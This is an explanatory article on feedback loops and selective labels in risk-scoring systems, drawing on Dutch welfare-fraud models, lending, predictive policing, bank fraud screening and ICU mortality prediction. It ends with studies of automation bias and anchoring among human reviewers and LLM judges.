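Rotterdam trained its model on people it had already investigated. About half of them were labeled "fraud", which covered both deliberate and accidental violations. When the city investigated people at random, it found violations in only about 21% of cases. The rate was higher in the training data because the city had chosen many of those people for a reason, such as an anonymous tip, an investigation of a particular group or a high score from the model. The city retrained the model every year with results from all these sources, so the model, like the childcare model, learned partly from its own selections.

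Mixing investigations from different sources can create false patterns even if every label is correct. Lighthouse gives the example of a city that finds more fraud through tips than through other investigations. If more of the tips concern women, a model will associate women with fraud, even if women commit no more of it than men.

The training data included especially few young people. A representative set of that size would have included about 880 people under 27, but Rotterdam's had 52. Yet age was the model's most important input, and younger people received higher scores.

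Lighthouse tested how the model treated different groups by copying the training data, changing one characteristic for everyone and comparing the new scores. Listing everyone as a woman produced about 1.25 times as many high-risk scores as listing everyone as a man. Listing everyone as speaking poor Dutch produced about 2.2 times as many as listing everyone as speaking good Dutch. When Lighthouse changed several characteristics at once, migrant mothers were more than five times as likely as single Dutch men to be flagged.

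These tests show what raised a score, but not whether the higher scores were mistaken. To check that, Lighthouse needed to know which people in the data had actually broken the rules, and the city did not release those labels. Lighthouse therefore could not calculate how often the model wrongly flagged women compared with men. The labels would have allowed it to compare the model with the officials' conclusions, which might also have been biased.

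Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If this refers to the share of investigations that found a violation, the model would have raised that share from 21% to about 32%, and about two-thirds of investigations would still have found nothing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who examined a different measure of accuracy for Lighthouse, called the model "essentially random guessing". The city suspended the model in 2021 and later said its own tests had found bias that it could not remove.

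### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried hard to avoid these problems when it built Smart Check, a model that screened new welfare applications and sent suspicious ones, those scoring above 0.56, to an investigator. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. Smart Check used only 15 inputs, none of which directly recorded gender or ethnic background, and the city chose a type of model that lets people inspect how it calculates a score.

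The training data again came from past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports, which analysed Smart Check with the city's help, more than half the examples were labelled "investigation-worthy", though caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that officials could interpret the label differently.

This difference makes the scores misleadingly high. Suppose half the training examples were worth investigating, but only 7% of real applicants are. A score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44 in the training data, so the applicant's details are about 1.27 times as common among people worth investigating as among others. At the real odds of 7 to 93, the same details give a probability of only about 9%. Rotterdam's scores were probably too high as well, but the city investigated a limited number of people from the top of its ranking, so inflated scores did not lead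 to more investigations. Amsterdam used a fixed threshold, so inflated scores could lead to more investigations there.

Lighthouse obtained these results for the first version of Smart Check:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
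| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By most of these measures the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, but its flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. Both can be true because officials, judging from the figures, labelled about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. If the groups really differed in this way, an imperfect model could not have been equally fair by every measure. If the difference came from officials' prejudice, some of the apparently correct flags on non-Dutch applicants were mistakes. The table doesn't show which explanation is right.

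The city wanted the model to wrongly flag the same share of all the people in each group, because a needless investigation can harm people. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones.

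To correct this, the city changed how much each training example counted. Suppose officials had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants as worth investigating. Counting each of those 60 as 0.83 of a person and each of those 40 as 1.25 gives a total of about 50 for each group. Counting the remaining 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25 each and the remaining 60 Western applicants as 0.83 each also gives about 50 per group. Both groups then have the same weighted share of applicants labelled as worth investigating. But reweighting does not correct any labels, so an innocent person whom an official marked as suspicious is still labelled that way in the training data.

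In tests, the reweighting removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and other people, which the city had not tried to correct.

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all new applications, this time with real consequences. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, a reversal of the earlier bias, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The three-month pilot may have been too small to distinguish some of these differences from chance, and Lighthouse could not explain the reversal.

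Caseworkers had shown similar biases before the pilot. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and apparently less likely to wrongly investigate people with a foreign nationality than people with only Dutch nationality. The city could not compare the model and the caseworkers directly during the pilot, because the model had replaced the manual screening.

Smart Check also failed at its main task. The number of investigations rose, and the share that found a problem was hardly higher than when caseworkers chose whom to investigate. Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, which the city could easily have fixed. But Amsterdam announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the project.

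### Are models easier to correct than caseworkers?

The best argument for these models is that officials have to choose whom to check somehow, and their own choices are biased too. A model's bias can at least be measured. Lighthouse ran the same 12,000 people through Rotterdam's model twice, once as men and once as women, a test nobody could run on a caseworker.

Amsterdam's experience supports the argument. The city measured the bias of its caseworkers as well as its model, had experts recheck the flags, and stopped the project when the results were poor. But it also found that correcting one kind of bias in old data did not guarantee fair results on new applications.

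Rotterdam ran its model for about four years and could have audited it much earlier. The code included a script for checking whether the model selected too many people of a particular age, gender or district, but the city told Lighthouse that it had not used the script.

The childcare model is the strongest evidence against relying on audits. The nationality indicator appeared on the model's scorecards, visible to anyone with access. Yet the tax authority, when asked in July 2017, told the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the head of the benefits department admitted in April 2019 that the earlier answers had been wrong or incomplete. The department had regularly evaluated the model's technical workings and how much money it recovered, but did not properly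 examine whom the model was selecting until late 2019.

Being able to audit a model helps only if someone audits it and has the power to stop its use. The auditor also needs better labels than those the model learned from. An audit that compares the childcare model with officials' decisions would count a claim stopped over a missing receipt as a success.

### The dispute over banning risk profiling

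Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) goes further and calls for a ban on risk profiling in welfare, policing and migration, even when a person makes the final decision. One of its main arguments is that welfare-fraud models lack reliable ground truth. A bank can ask a customer whether she made a card payment and usually get a reliable answer. But welfare fraud depends on intent, which may take years and a court case to establish, so authorities train their models on mistakes instead, as they did in all three Dutch cases.

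Others in the Netherlands think better testing could make some profiles acceptable. Algorithm Audit, a non-profit, uses random samples to test whether a characteristic predicts violations, then checks whether it is a stand-in for something like ethnicity. In 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published a framework for comparing a profile's results with those of random checks.

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used a profile to look for misuse of student grants. Checks based on the profile found misuse in 28–39% of cases, while random checks found it in 3.6–3.8%. The Dutch education ministry eventually concluded that the profile was discriminatory but maintained that it was more effective than random selection. Amnesty International replies that more than 60% of the students selected had done nothing wrong, and argues that almost any targeted selection will beat random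 checks when violations are rare.

This last claim is mistaken. A profile unrelated to misuse would find it about as often as random checks do, however rare misuse is. If officials judged both groups of students by the same standard, DUO's profile did contain information about misuse. But that does not make it lawful or fair. Algorithm Audit found in its tests that one criterion, how far students lived from their parents, was closely linked to having a migration background, and judged the criterion inappropriate even though it predicted misuse.

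Amnesty is right that random samples solve only part of the problem. They show how often officials find violations among people they had no reason to suspect, but those findings can still be wrong. If officials applied the childcare rules as strictly to randomly selected claims as they did to others, the labels from the random sample contained the same kind of error.

Amnesty would accept random checks in place of profiling, but they would reach far more innocent people for each violation found. By DUO's lower figure, 1,000 profile-based checks would find 280 cases of misuse and bother 720 innocent students. Finding 280 cases at random would take about 7,600 checks, some 7,300 of them on innocent students. Those students would come from every background, whereas the profile placed much more of the burden on students from migrant families.

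## Experiments on models retrained on their own decisions

A student finance agency can check students it has no reason to suspect, but a lender can't check whether the people it refused would have repaid, because they never got a loan.

The problem of *selective labels* arises when an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. A lender that approves 600 of 1,000 applicants learns the outcomes of only those 600 loans, and it trains its next model on them. The lender then uses that model to choose the next borrowers. This creates a *feedback loop*, in which a system's decisions shape the data later used to train it or its successor.

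*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example of how far retraining on its own decisions can push a model off course. Put in terms of lending, suppose every applicant would repay, 90% of them rent their homes and 10% own them, and the model can adjust only how strongly it favours owners. With data on everyone, the best setting is no preference. But a lender that starts with even a slight preference approves only owners and sees them all repay, so retraining pushes the preference to its maximum. Renters never get a loan, although the applicants have not changed. Real models have more to adjust, so the example doesn't show how far off course retraining usually pushes them.

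### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Lenders have long tried to fill the gap with *reject inference*, estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes several methods. The lender can train a model on its borrowers, use it to score the people it refused, and label everyone beyond a cutoff as a defaulter. It can also group refused applicants by score and assume a default rate for each group, usually higher than the rate among borrowers with the same scores. A third method gives extra weight to borrowers who resemble refused applicants. This method assumes that a person's chance of default doesn't depend on whether the lender accepted them, according to *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019).

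That assumption can easily fail. Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same income, job and debts on file. The lender approves 600 of them, and 30 default (5%). If the lender stopped at 600 because it ran out of money, 5% is a sensible estimate for the other 400, or 20 defaults. But perhaps a loan officer refused those 400 because courts had ordered them to pay old debts, a fact missing from the model's data. Their true default rate might then be 20%, or 80 defaults. The lender's repayment records would look the same either way. Statisticians call the labels "missing at random" in the first case and "missing not at random" in the second.

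*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) analyses 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 applicants, 169 of whom defaulted. The default rate among all applicants would be 1.7% if every refused applicant would have repaid, and 61% if none would have. The true rate is surely far from both extremes, but only an assumption can narrow the range. The paper concludes that the data do not identify what reject inference is supposed to correct.

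It also cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that reject inference in a retraining cycle can raise a model's accuracy while its recall falls sharply. Recall is the share of relevant cases that a model identifies. If 4% of borrowers default, a model that predicts no defaults is 96% accurate but has a recall of zero.

Kozodoi and colleagues could test reject inference properly because they had data from a lender that had approved some loans at random. The data showed whether people the scoring model would have refused repaid their loans. They concluded that reject inference had only "modest potential" to improve the models, and that tests on previously accepted borrowers gave misleading results. Correcting the estimate of a model's performance was more useful. When the lender used the corrected estimate to decide how many applicants to approve, profit rose by about 8%.

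Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious approach. The lender sets a range for a refused applicant's chance of repaying, such as 60–90%, instead of guessing one outcome, and trains the model for the worst case within that range. In their lending simulation, this worked almost as well as training on every applicant's actual outcome. But someone has to choose a range that contains the true chance, and a range wide enough to ensure this may be too wide to be useful.

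### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. The crimes they find there become new records. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues model this with an urn of coloured balls.

One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds balls that represent crime records, red for A and black for B. Every morning someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. The basic version of the model assumes that officers find crime at its true rate, that only patrols create records, and that the software uses only the number of records.

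Suppose the two neighbourhoods have exactly the same crime rate and start with one record each. A run might begin like this, leaving out days when the officer finds nothing, because they don't change the urn:

| Draw | Chance of going to A | Officer goes to | Records afterwards (A:B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | A | 2:1 |
| 2 | 67% | A | 3:1 |
| 3 | 75% | A | 4:1 |
| 4 | 80% | | |

This result is not unusual, because half of all runs begin with three records in a row from one place. The chance that the first three records all come from A is ½ × ⅔ × ¾, or one in four, and the chance for B is the same. If the officer tossed a coin each morning, only a quarter of runs would begin this way.

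Later patrols don't correct for early luck. In the long run, every division of patrols between A and B is equally likely. In one run out of five, therefore, one of two identical neighbourhoods ends up with more than 90% of patrols. If the urn starts with many records, the long-run division depends less on luck and more on those records. The two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents in the researchers' data had 609 and 379. Even if their true crime rates were equal, the urn would keep sending about 62% of patrols to the first area.

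When the true rates differ, every patrol in the urn model eventually goes to the area with more crime. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%. When both areas have equal numbers of records, the 11% area produces about 52% of the new ones. Once it has 60% of the records, it produces 62% of the new ones. Its share of new records always exceeds its share of old ones, so its share of the total keeps growing.

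This can take a very long time, though. If both areas start with 100 records and no record expires, the second area needs about 135,000 patrols on average to reach a 60% share. The urn would have to hold more than three trillion records before that share reached 90%. A bigger difference in crime rates speeds this up, and so does discarding old records, because each new record then counts for more.

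In the researchers' Oakland simulation, each ball in the urn had a 1% chance of being removed each day. They estimated from drug-use data that the busier of the two areas should get 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share moved towards 100%.

Residents also report crimes, including in places where no officer is on patrol. When the researchers gave these reports the same weight as crimes found by officers, the runaway feedback mostly stopped. By their formula, the busier area would eventually get about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 56.7%. This assumes that people in both areas report crime at its true rate.

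Their correction discards each record with a probability equal to its area's share of patrols. Suppose the two areas have equal crime rates, and 90 of 100 patrols go to A and find nine crimes, while ten go to B and find one. Each record from A has a 90% chance of being discarded and each record from B a 10% chance, which leaves 0.9 of a record from each area on average. In the simulations, the corrected urn settled near the true rates. When the researchers filtered the data in the same way for PredPol, a commercial program, its predictions fluctuated around the right level. The correction discards most of the data, which weighting the records instead would avoid, and it can't correct for officers being quicker to record an offence in one neighbourhood than in the other.

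The urn model is flawed because it compares numbers of records without adjusting for how many patrols produced them. The welfare models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam avoided this flaw because they were also trained on investigations that found nothing.

### Refused applications counted as fraud

When a bank blocks an application to open an account, it can't find out whether the applicant was a fraudster, because the account never exists. Banks commonly label the blocked application as fraud anyway and train the next model on it. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) tested the effects of this practice in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*. They describe it as a case of *performative prediction*, in which a prediction influences the outcome it predicts.

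If a model screens 100,000 applications, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, it produces 4,950 false flags. All 1,000 frauds are also labeled "fraud", either because the model flags them or because the bank discovers them later. The next training set therefore contains 5,950 applications labeled "fraud", and only 17% of them are fraudulent.

The bank's own accuracy checks make this harder to notice. The bank sets the next model to flag 5% of the applications labelled honest, which no longer include the 4,950. Suppose the next applicants are similar, and the new model flags everyone who resembles those 4,950 plus 5% of the other honest applicants. The model then flags nearly 10% of honest applicants, while the bank still measures 5%.

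Pombal and colleagues used more than 500,000 real applications submitted online to a large bank over eight months, about 1% of which were fraudulent. They trained a model on three months of data, tuned it on the fourth and tested it on the fifth. They then moved forward a month and repeated the process, for four rounds in total. After the first round, the labels counted as fraud every application an earlier model had flagged, plus the frauds it had missed. Each model appeared to flag 5% of honest applicants.

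The rate for older applicants, measured against the original labels, rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last. The researchers also report a roughly threefold rise for younger applicants, but they print 15% for both rounds, apparently by mistake. The gap between the age groups also widened. Setting a separate threshold for each group, a common way to equalise false-positive rates, didn't reliably close the gap, because the bank would be equalising rates based on wrong labels. Discarding older data brought the apparent and real rates closer together but widened the gap between the groups.

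In the experiment, nobody clears a flagged applicant. A bank would do better if its staff phoned some of these people and corrected the labels.

Leaving a model without retraining isn't a solution either, because fraudsters adapt. In another experiment, the researchers added two artificial clues that made fraud easy to spot in one group in the training data, then made the clues useless in the test data, as if the fraudsters had caught on. The best models had relied on the two clues and neglected useful patterns elsewhere, so they became less accurate and less fair.

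### When a model labels its own training data

Errors don't have to grow without limit when a model learns from its own output. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a setting in which humans label some of the new training examples and the latest model labels the rest, as when some people tag their photos by hand and others let software do it.

Suppose a set of photos shows women in hospital uniforms, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the photos to distinguish them. A model that always picks the likelier answer will tag every woman as a nurse. If its tags go into the next training set, that set will have too many women labeled as nurses. A model that answers "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time, and "doctor" otherwise, makes more mistakes about individuals but keeps the proportions right.

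Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *consistently calibrated* if the model's labels have about the same mix as those in the data it learned from. The largest difference between the two mixes is *δ*. They prove that if each round adds *m* human labels and *k* model labels, the model's bias never exceeds *δ* × (*m* + *k*)/*m*.

Suppose a model always adds 2 percentage points to the excess of nurses in its training data, and people supply one in five new labels, all accurate. Once the data contain 8 points too many nurses, the model produces 10 points too many. Mixing its labels with the human ones brings the excess in the data back to 8 points, so it stops growing. The model's limit of 10 points is five times the 2 points it adds, as the formula predicts. The limit falls to 4 points if people supply half the labels, and there is no limit if they supply none.

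In the first experiment, half the training pictures showed dogs, and *δ* was small. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of pictures it labeled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. The model also became more accurate overall, because the training set had grown tenfold.

A second experiment used photos of activities such as cooking, in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people as women, so *δ* was about 20 points, and the formula gave a limit above 100%. After 16 rounds of retraining, the model labelled 97% as women. Even when humans supplied half the new labels, the share reached 95%. In activities where most people were men, the model increasingly labelled people as men.

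A third experiment, with a small language model, shows that a loop can also reduce an undesirable trait. When the model always searched for the most probable text, the share of toxic output fell from 14.5% to 11.5% over 13 rounds, because that share began below its level in the training data and the loop lowered it further. But the text became more repetitive, and the average number of quotation marks rose from 2.5 to 5.7. When the model chose its words partly at random, toxicity stayed the same and the quotation mark count barely changed.

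Enforcement systems usually choose the more likely answer. If reviewers would judge 60% of a certain kind of post to be violating, such a system will mark all of them as violations. A platform can't fairly remove 60% of these posts at random, but it could store the 60% probability for training instead of the verdict. Even when repeated retraining is stable, it only keeps the model close to the human labels, which may be wrong.

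Valdrighi and colleagues also restate a more general theorem about when retraining converges. Under certain conditions, each retraining multiplies the distance to a stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, where *ε* measures how much the data change when the model changes, *β* how strongly training responds to changed data, and *γ* how clearly the best model outperforms similar ones in training. Retraining converges if this ratio is below 1. If it is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of the original. But "stable" means only that the model fits the data it helps to produce, and the theorem assumes that the developers see every label, which a lender doesn't.

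Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, explains why retraining can still settle when the model strongly influences what it predicts. His explanation assumes that at least a small part of what the model predicts, the "stable signal", does not depend on the model. In card fraud, a customer's complaint about a payment she didn't make could be such a signal, but a refused application that the bank has simply marked as fraud contains none.

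### Predictions that change the outcome

The labels in the account-opening experiment were false, but a wrong prediction can also produce a true label by causing the outcome it predicted. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may switch from treatment to pain relief, and the patient may then die. The hospital correctly records a death, and that record becomes training data for the next model. Pagan and colleagues call this an outcome feedback loop. In their milder example, a lender charges a risky-looking borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

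Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the medical case with about 31,000 intensive-care records collected from 1996 to 2019. About 10% of the patients had died. When the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, the simulation changed the recorded outcome to death, either every time or with a probability that represented doctors' trust in the model. The researchers then retrained the model and reset its threshold to target a 20% false-positive rate.

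Of 100 patients, ten would die whatever the model predicted. If the model wrongly predicted death for 20% of the other 90 and the doctors always believed it, the new data would contain 28 deaths, 18 of them caused by the model. With this level of trust, the false-positive rate rose with each update.

In one test, AUC, one of the most common measures of a model's quality, stayed stable while the false-positive rate rose. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who dies than to a random survivor. It stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in nearly the same order, even though it predicted death for more of them.

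The simulation also shows why it is hard to choose an update schedule. With clean data, a model updated every year outperformed one left unchanged since 1997, but with the feedback loop, the unchanged model did better. Refitting only on the past year's data, which can help when hospital practice changes, was one of the worst options because it threw away the older, cleaner labels.

The false-positive rate rose more slowly when the doctors sometimes relied on their own judgment. In another version of the experiment, their trust fell as the model's measured false-positive rate rose. This worked for one kind of model but not for a random forest. The researchers measured the random forest's errors on the original training data, where errors became less frequent as its threshold rose. The doctors therefore trusted it more while it got worse on new patients.

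If the share of recorded deaths that the model had predicted jumps soon after a hospital starts using it, that is a warning sign that the model may be causing some of those deaths. In the example above, a model that correctly predicted seven of the ten original deaths would seem to have predicted 25 of 28, or 89%.

Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. When doctors trust the model completely, the simulation turns every false prediction of death into a death, but many real patients would survive a doctor's mistake.

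### How much of this happens in practice?

Most of these results come from simulations, in which the researchers decide how people and records respond. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on feedback loops and concluded that a loop can preserve, reinforce or reduce a bias. A reduction occurred in practice in the Dutch childcare model, where the nationality indicator lost influence as staff added new cases.

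The direction also depends on local data. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using the city's crime records. They compared PredPol's method with two versions of ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers where recent crimes cluster. They ran the comparison in eight settings, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents' reports counted.

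All the methods could produce feedback loops. On average, PredPol's method detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, and in five it divided officers most evenly between Black and White neighbourhoods. The researchers warn that its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. But in five settings the racial gap in officer numbers changed fastest under the short-term version of hot-spot policing. In some cases the loop sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what the earlier Oakland study had found.

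The best-known field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed arrests from the trial in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The map came from either an algorithm or a police analyst, selected at random each day, and the officers didn't know which.

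The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the boxes and the other days, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). When the algorithm chose the boxes, total arrests in the divisions stayed about the same or fell slightly. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, but so many more crimes occurred there that arrests per crime did not rise. In one division, the rate fell from 14.9% to 8.5%.

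This is evidence against the claim that predictive policing must make arrests more racially skewed. But the trial compared an algorithm with human analysts, so it could have produced the same results if both sent officers to the wrong places, or if officers arrested Black and Latino people too readily whether the algorithm or the analysts directed them. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the arrests were biased. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, though they thought it unlikely that these had increased unnoticed.

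The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. It lasted between 167 and 239 days in each division, and Semsar and colleagues point out that its analysis did not examine where police became concentrated after long use of the algorithm. The trial also switched between the algorithm's map and the analyst's from day to day. If the algorithm's patrols had distorted the division's crime records, the analyst would presumably have worked from the same distorted records the next day, so a loop could have changed both maps without producing any difference between them.

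The algorithm was also unlikely to produce the loop in Ensign and colleagues' basic model, because it learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report themselves. Police made twice as many arrests inside its boxes as inside the analyst's, so if it had learned from arrests, its own choices would have given it twice as many new records as the analyst's. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests, or offences that officers can choose to overlook.

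They argue that most predictive policing software relies on crimes that the public reports. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) likewise notes that current systems use arrests as only one of several sources, so a model based on arrests alone probably exaggerates the danger. But reports can be biased too. In a simulation of Bogotá that Semsar and colleagues describe, districts where victims rarely called the police got fewer predicted hot spots than their true crime rates justified.

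Another reason for caution is that several researchers who wrote the original 2015 paper on the Los Angeles trial had a financial stake in PredPol, according to *What Works in American Policing*, a review of the evidence by the R Street Institute, a think tank. The 2015 paper reported that the software reduced crime modestly. The research organisation RAND ran a randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no meaningful drop in property crime.

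The evidence that working systems have selective labels is stronger than the evidence that those labels lead to runaway loops. Kozodoi and colleagues used randomly approved loans to show that a real lender's records gave a misleading picture of its applicants. Content moderation also has selective labels. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a system that checks the quality of content for a company and passes some items without human review. Staff label most of the items the system sends them, but they learn about mistakes among the passed items only by auditing a sample.

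A better test of predictive policing would assign whole districts to one method for several years and keep each group's records separate, so that a feedback loop in one group couldn't spread to the other. Researchers would also need a measure of crime that doesn't depend on where the police go, such as a survey of residents.

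## Reviewers, human and AI, who see the earlier verdict

A city can check its police records by surveying residents. A moderation team or fraud office more often checks a flag by asking someone to review the case, and that reviewer usually sees the flag first. If the flag sways her, her agreement partly repeats it, and anyone who counts that agreement as a new finding will be too certain, as with the two offices that shared one record.

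*Anchoring* is the tendency to shift a judgment toward a number or answer one has just seen, even an irrelevant one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) recounts a classic experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the UN. They guessed 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

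*Automation bias* means following a machine's recommendation even when available information shows it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes errors of commission, such as punishing someone because of a wrong flag, from errors of omission, such as missing a violation because nothing flagged it. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore useful advice after seeing a machine err.

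### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a model that scores the risk to the children from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, the screen marked an investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

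A fault then fed the model wrong data, often zeros in place of a family's real history. De-Arteaga and her co-authors recalculated the scores from the correct data and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners sent 66% of all calls marked mandatory on to be investigated, but only 57% of those the fault had wrongly marked. They also caught scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Social workers who followed up accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the rest, so the screeners had probably noticed real problems.

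The workers paid some attention to the model. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls it would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards 71%. They were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with similar scores that were correct. They investigated more than half of the wrongly marked families, although nobody knows how many they would have investigated without the mark. The "correct" score was only the model's estimate, so the study shows that workers resisted a data fault, but it doesn't show that they could tell when a properly working model was wrong.

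### Doctors who followed wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found much less resistance. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. In fact the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

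| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares correct advice with incorrect advice, so part of each gap may be there because correct advice helped. But when the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were still wrong four times out of five.

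The hotline workers had several advantages over the radiologists. They had heard the caller's account, which the model lacked, and could open the family records, which still showed the correct history. The radiologists had only the image that the AI had supposedly already read. The AI's suggestion also answered the exact question they faced, whereas the hotline workers weighed the risk score among several considerations. The hotline workers had also learned to do the job without the score, while the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. De-Arteaga and her co-authors credit the workers' access to the data and their earlier training, but could not test either explanation.

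Training in the use of AI is not enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors whose recommendations were free of errors scored 84.9%, while those given deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. Like the hotline staff, the doctors were free to disagree, but the staff could listen to the caller, whereas the doctors had no patient to examine.

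Wrong reassurance may even make people look less. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists typically found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly indicated there was none. Eye tracking showed they also spent less time looking at the cancers.

### Agreement that people borrow from a machine

Reviewers who see the same suggestion may agree because of it, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it looks. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked people to tag quotes from community conversations about Covid vaccines with any of 20 themes. Five people tagged each quote. Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 would have proposed. When other annotators saw GPT-4's tags, the majority chose 81–87% of them, whether or not the tags were labelled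 as coming from an AI. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five people chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

The researchers then used each set of human tags to grade GPT-4. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.47 against the unaided tags and 0.79 against the tags from people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's own tags were the same both times. The task was subjective and the annotators were not experts, so some of GPT-4's tags may have been better than theirs. But the higher score doesn't show this, because GPT-4's suggestions had influenced the tags it was graded against.

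Human reviewers don't accept every earlier verdict they see. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) studied staff who check AI-generated video ads for errors, with other AI models pointing out possible problems. The staff rejected 153 of 187 findings about mispronounced words. They were much more receptive to findings that an ad showed the product incorrectly. Reviewers who saw those findings marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, compared with 26% for reviewers who saw the same ads without them.

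Either the first group accepted false flags or the second group missed real defects, and probably both happened. On a separate set of scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the AI's findings, 46% of the AI's product flags were correct. Staff accepted 75% of its product flags in the main review, but those ads may have contained more defects.

### Language models shown an earlier verdict

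Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether anchoring also affects language models that judge other systems' work. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts included a note that the text was a revision and that an earlier attempt had received a certain score, which the researchers had picked at random from scores below 4.

Across about 185,000 valid scores, seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's barely moved. For one text that the researchers examined closely, GPT-4.1's score was almost the same whether the earlier score was 1 or 3.9.

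A second experiment was closer to enforcement. It used 441 marketing campaign messages that people had classified as compliant, drifting from the rules, or prohibited. An older model, Llama 3 8B, had classified 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly, and GPT-4.1 judged them all again. The researchers replaced Llama's correct labels with wrong ones.

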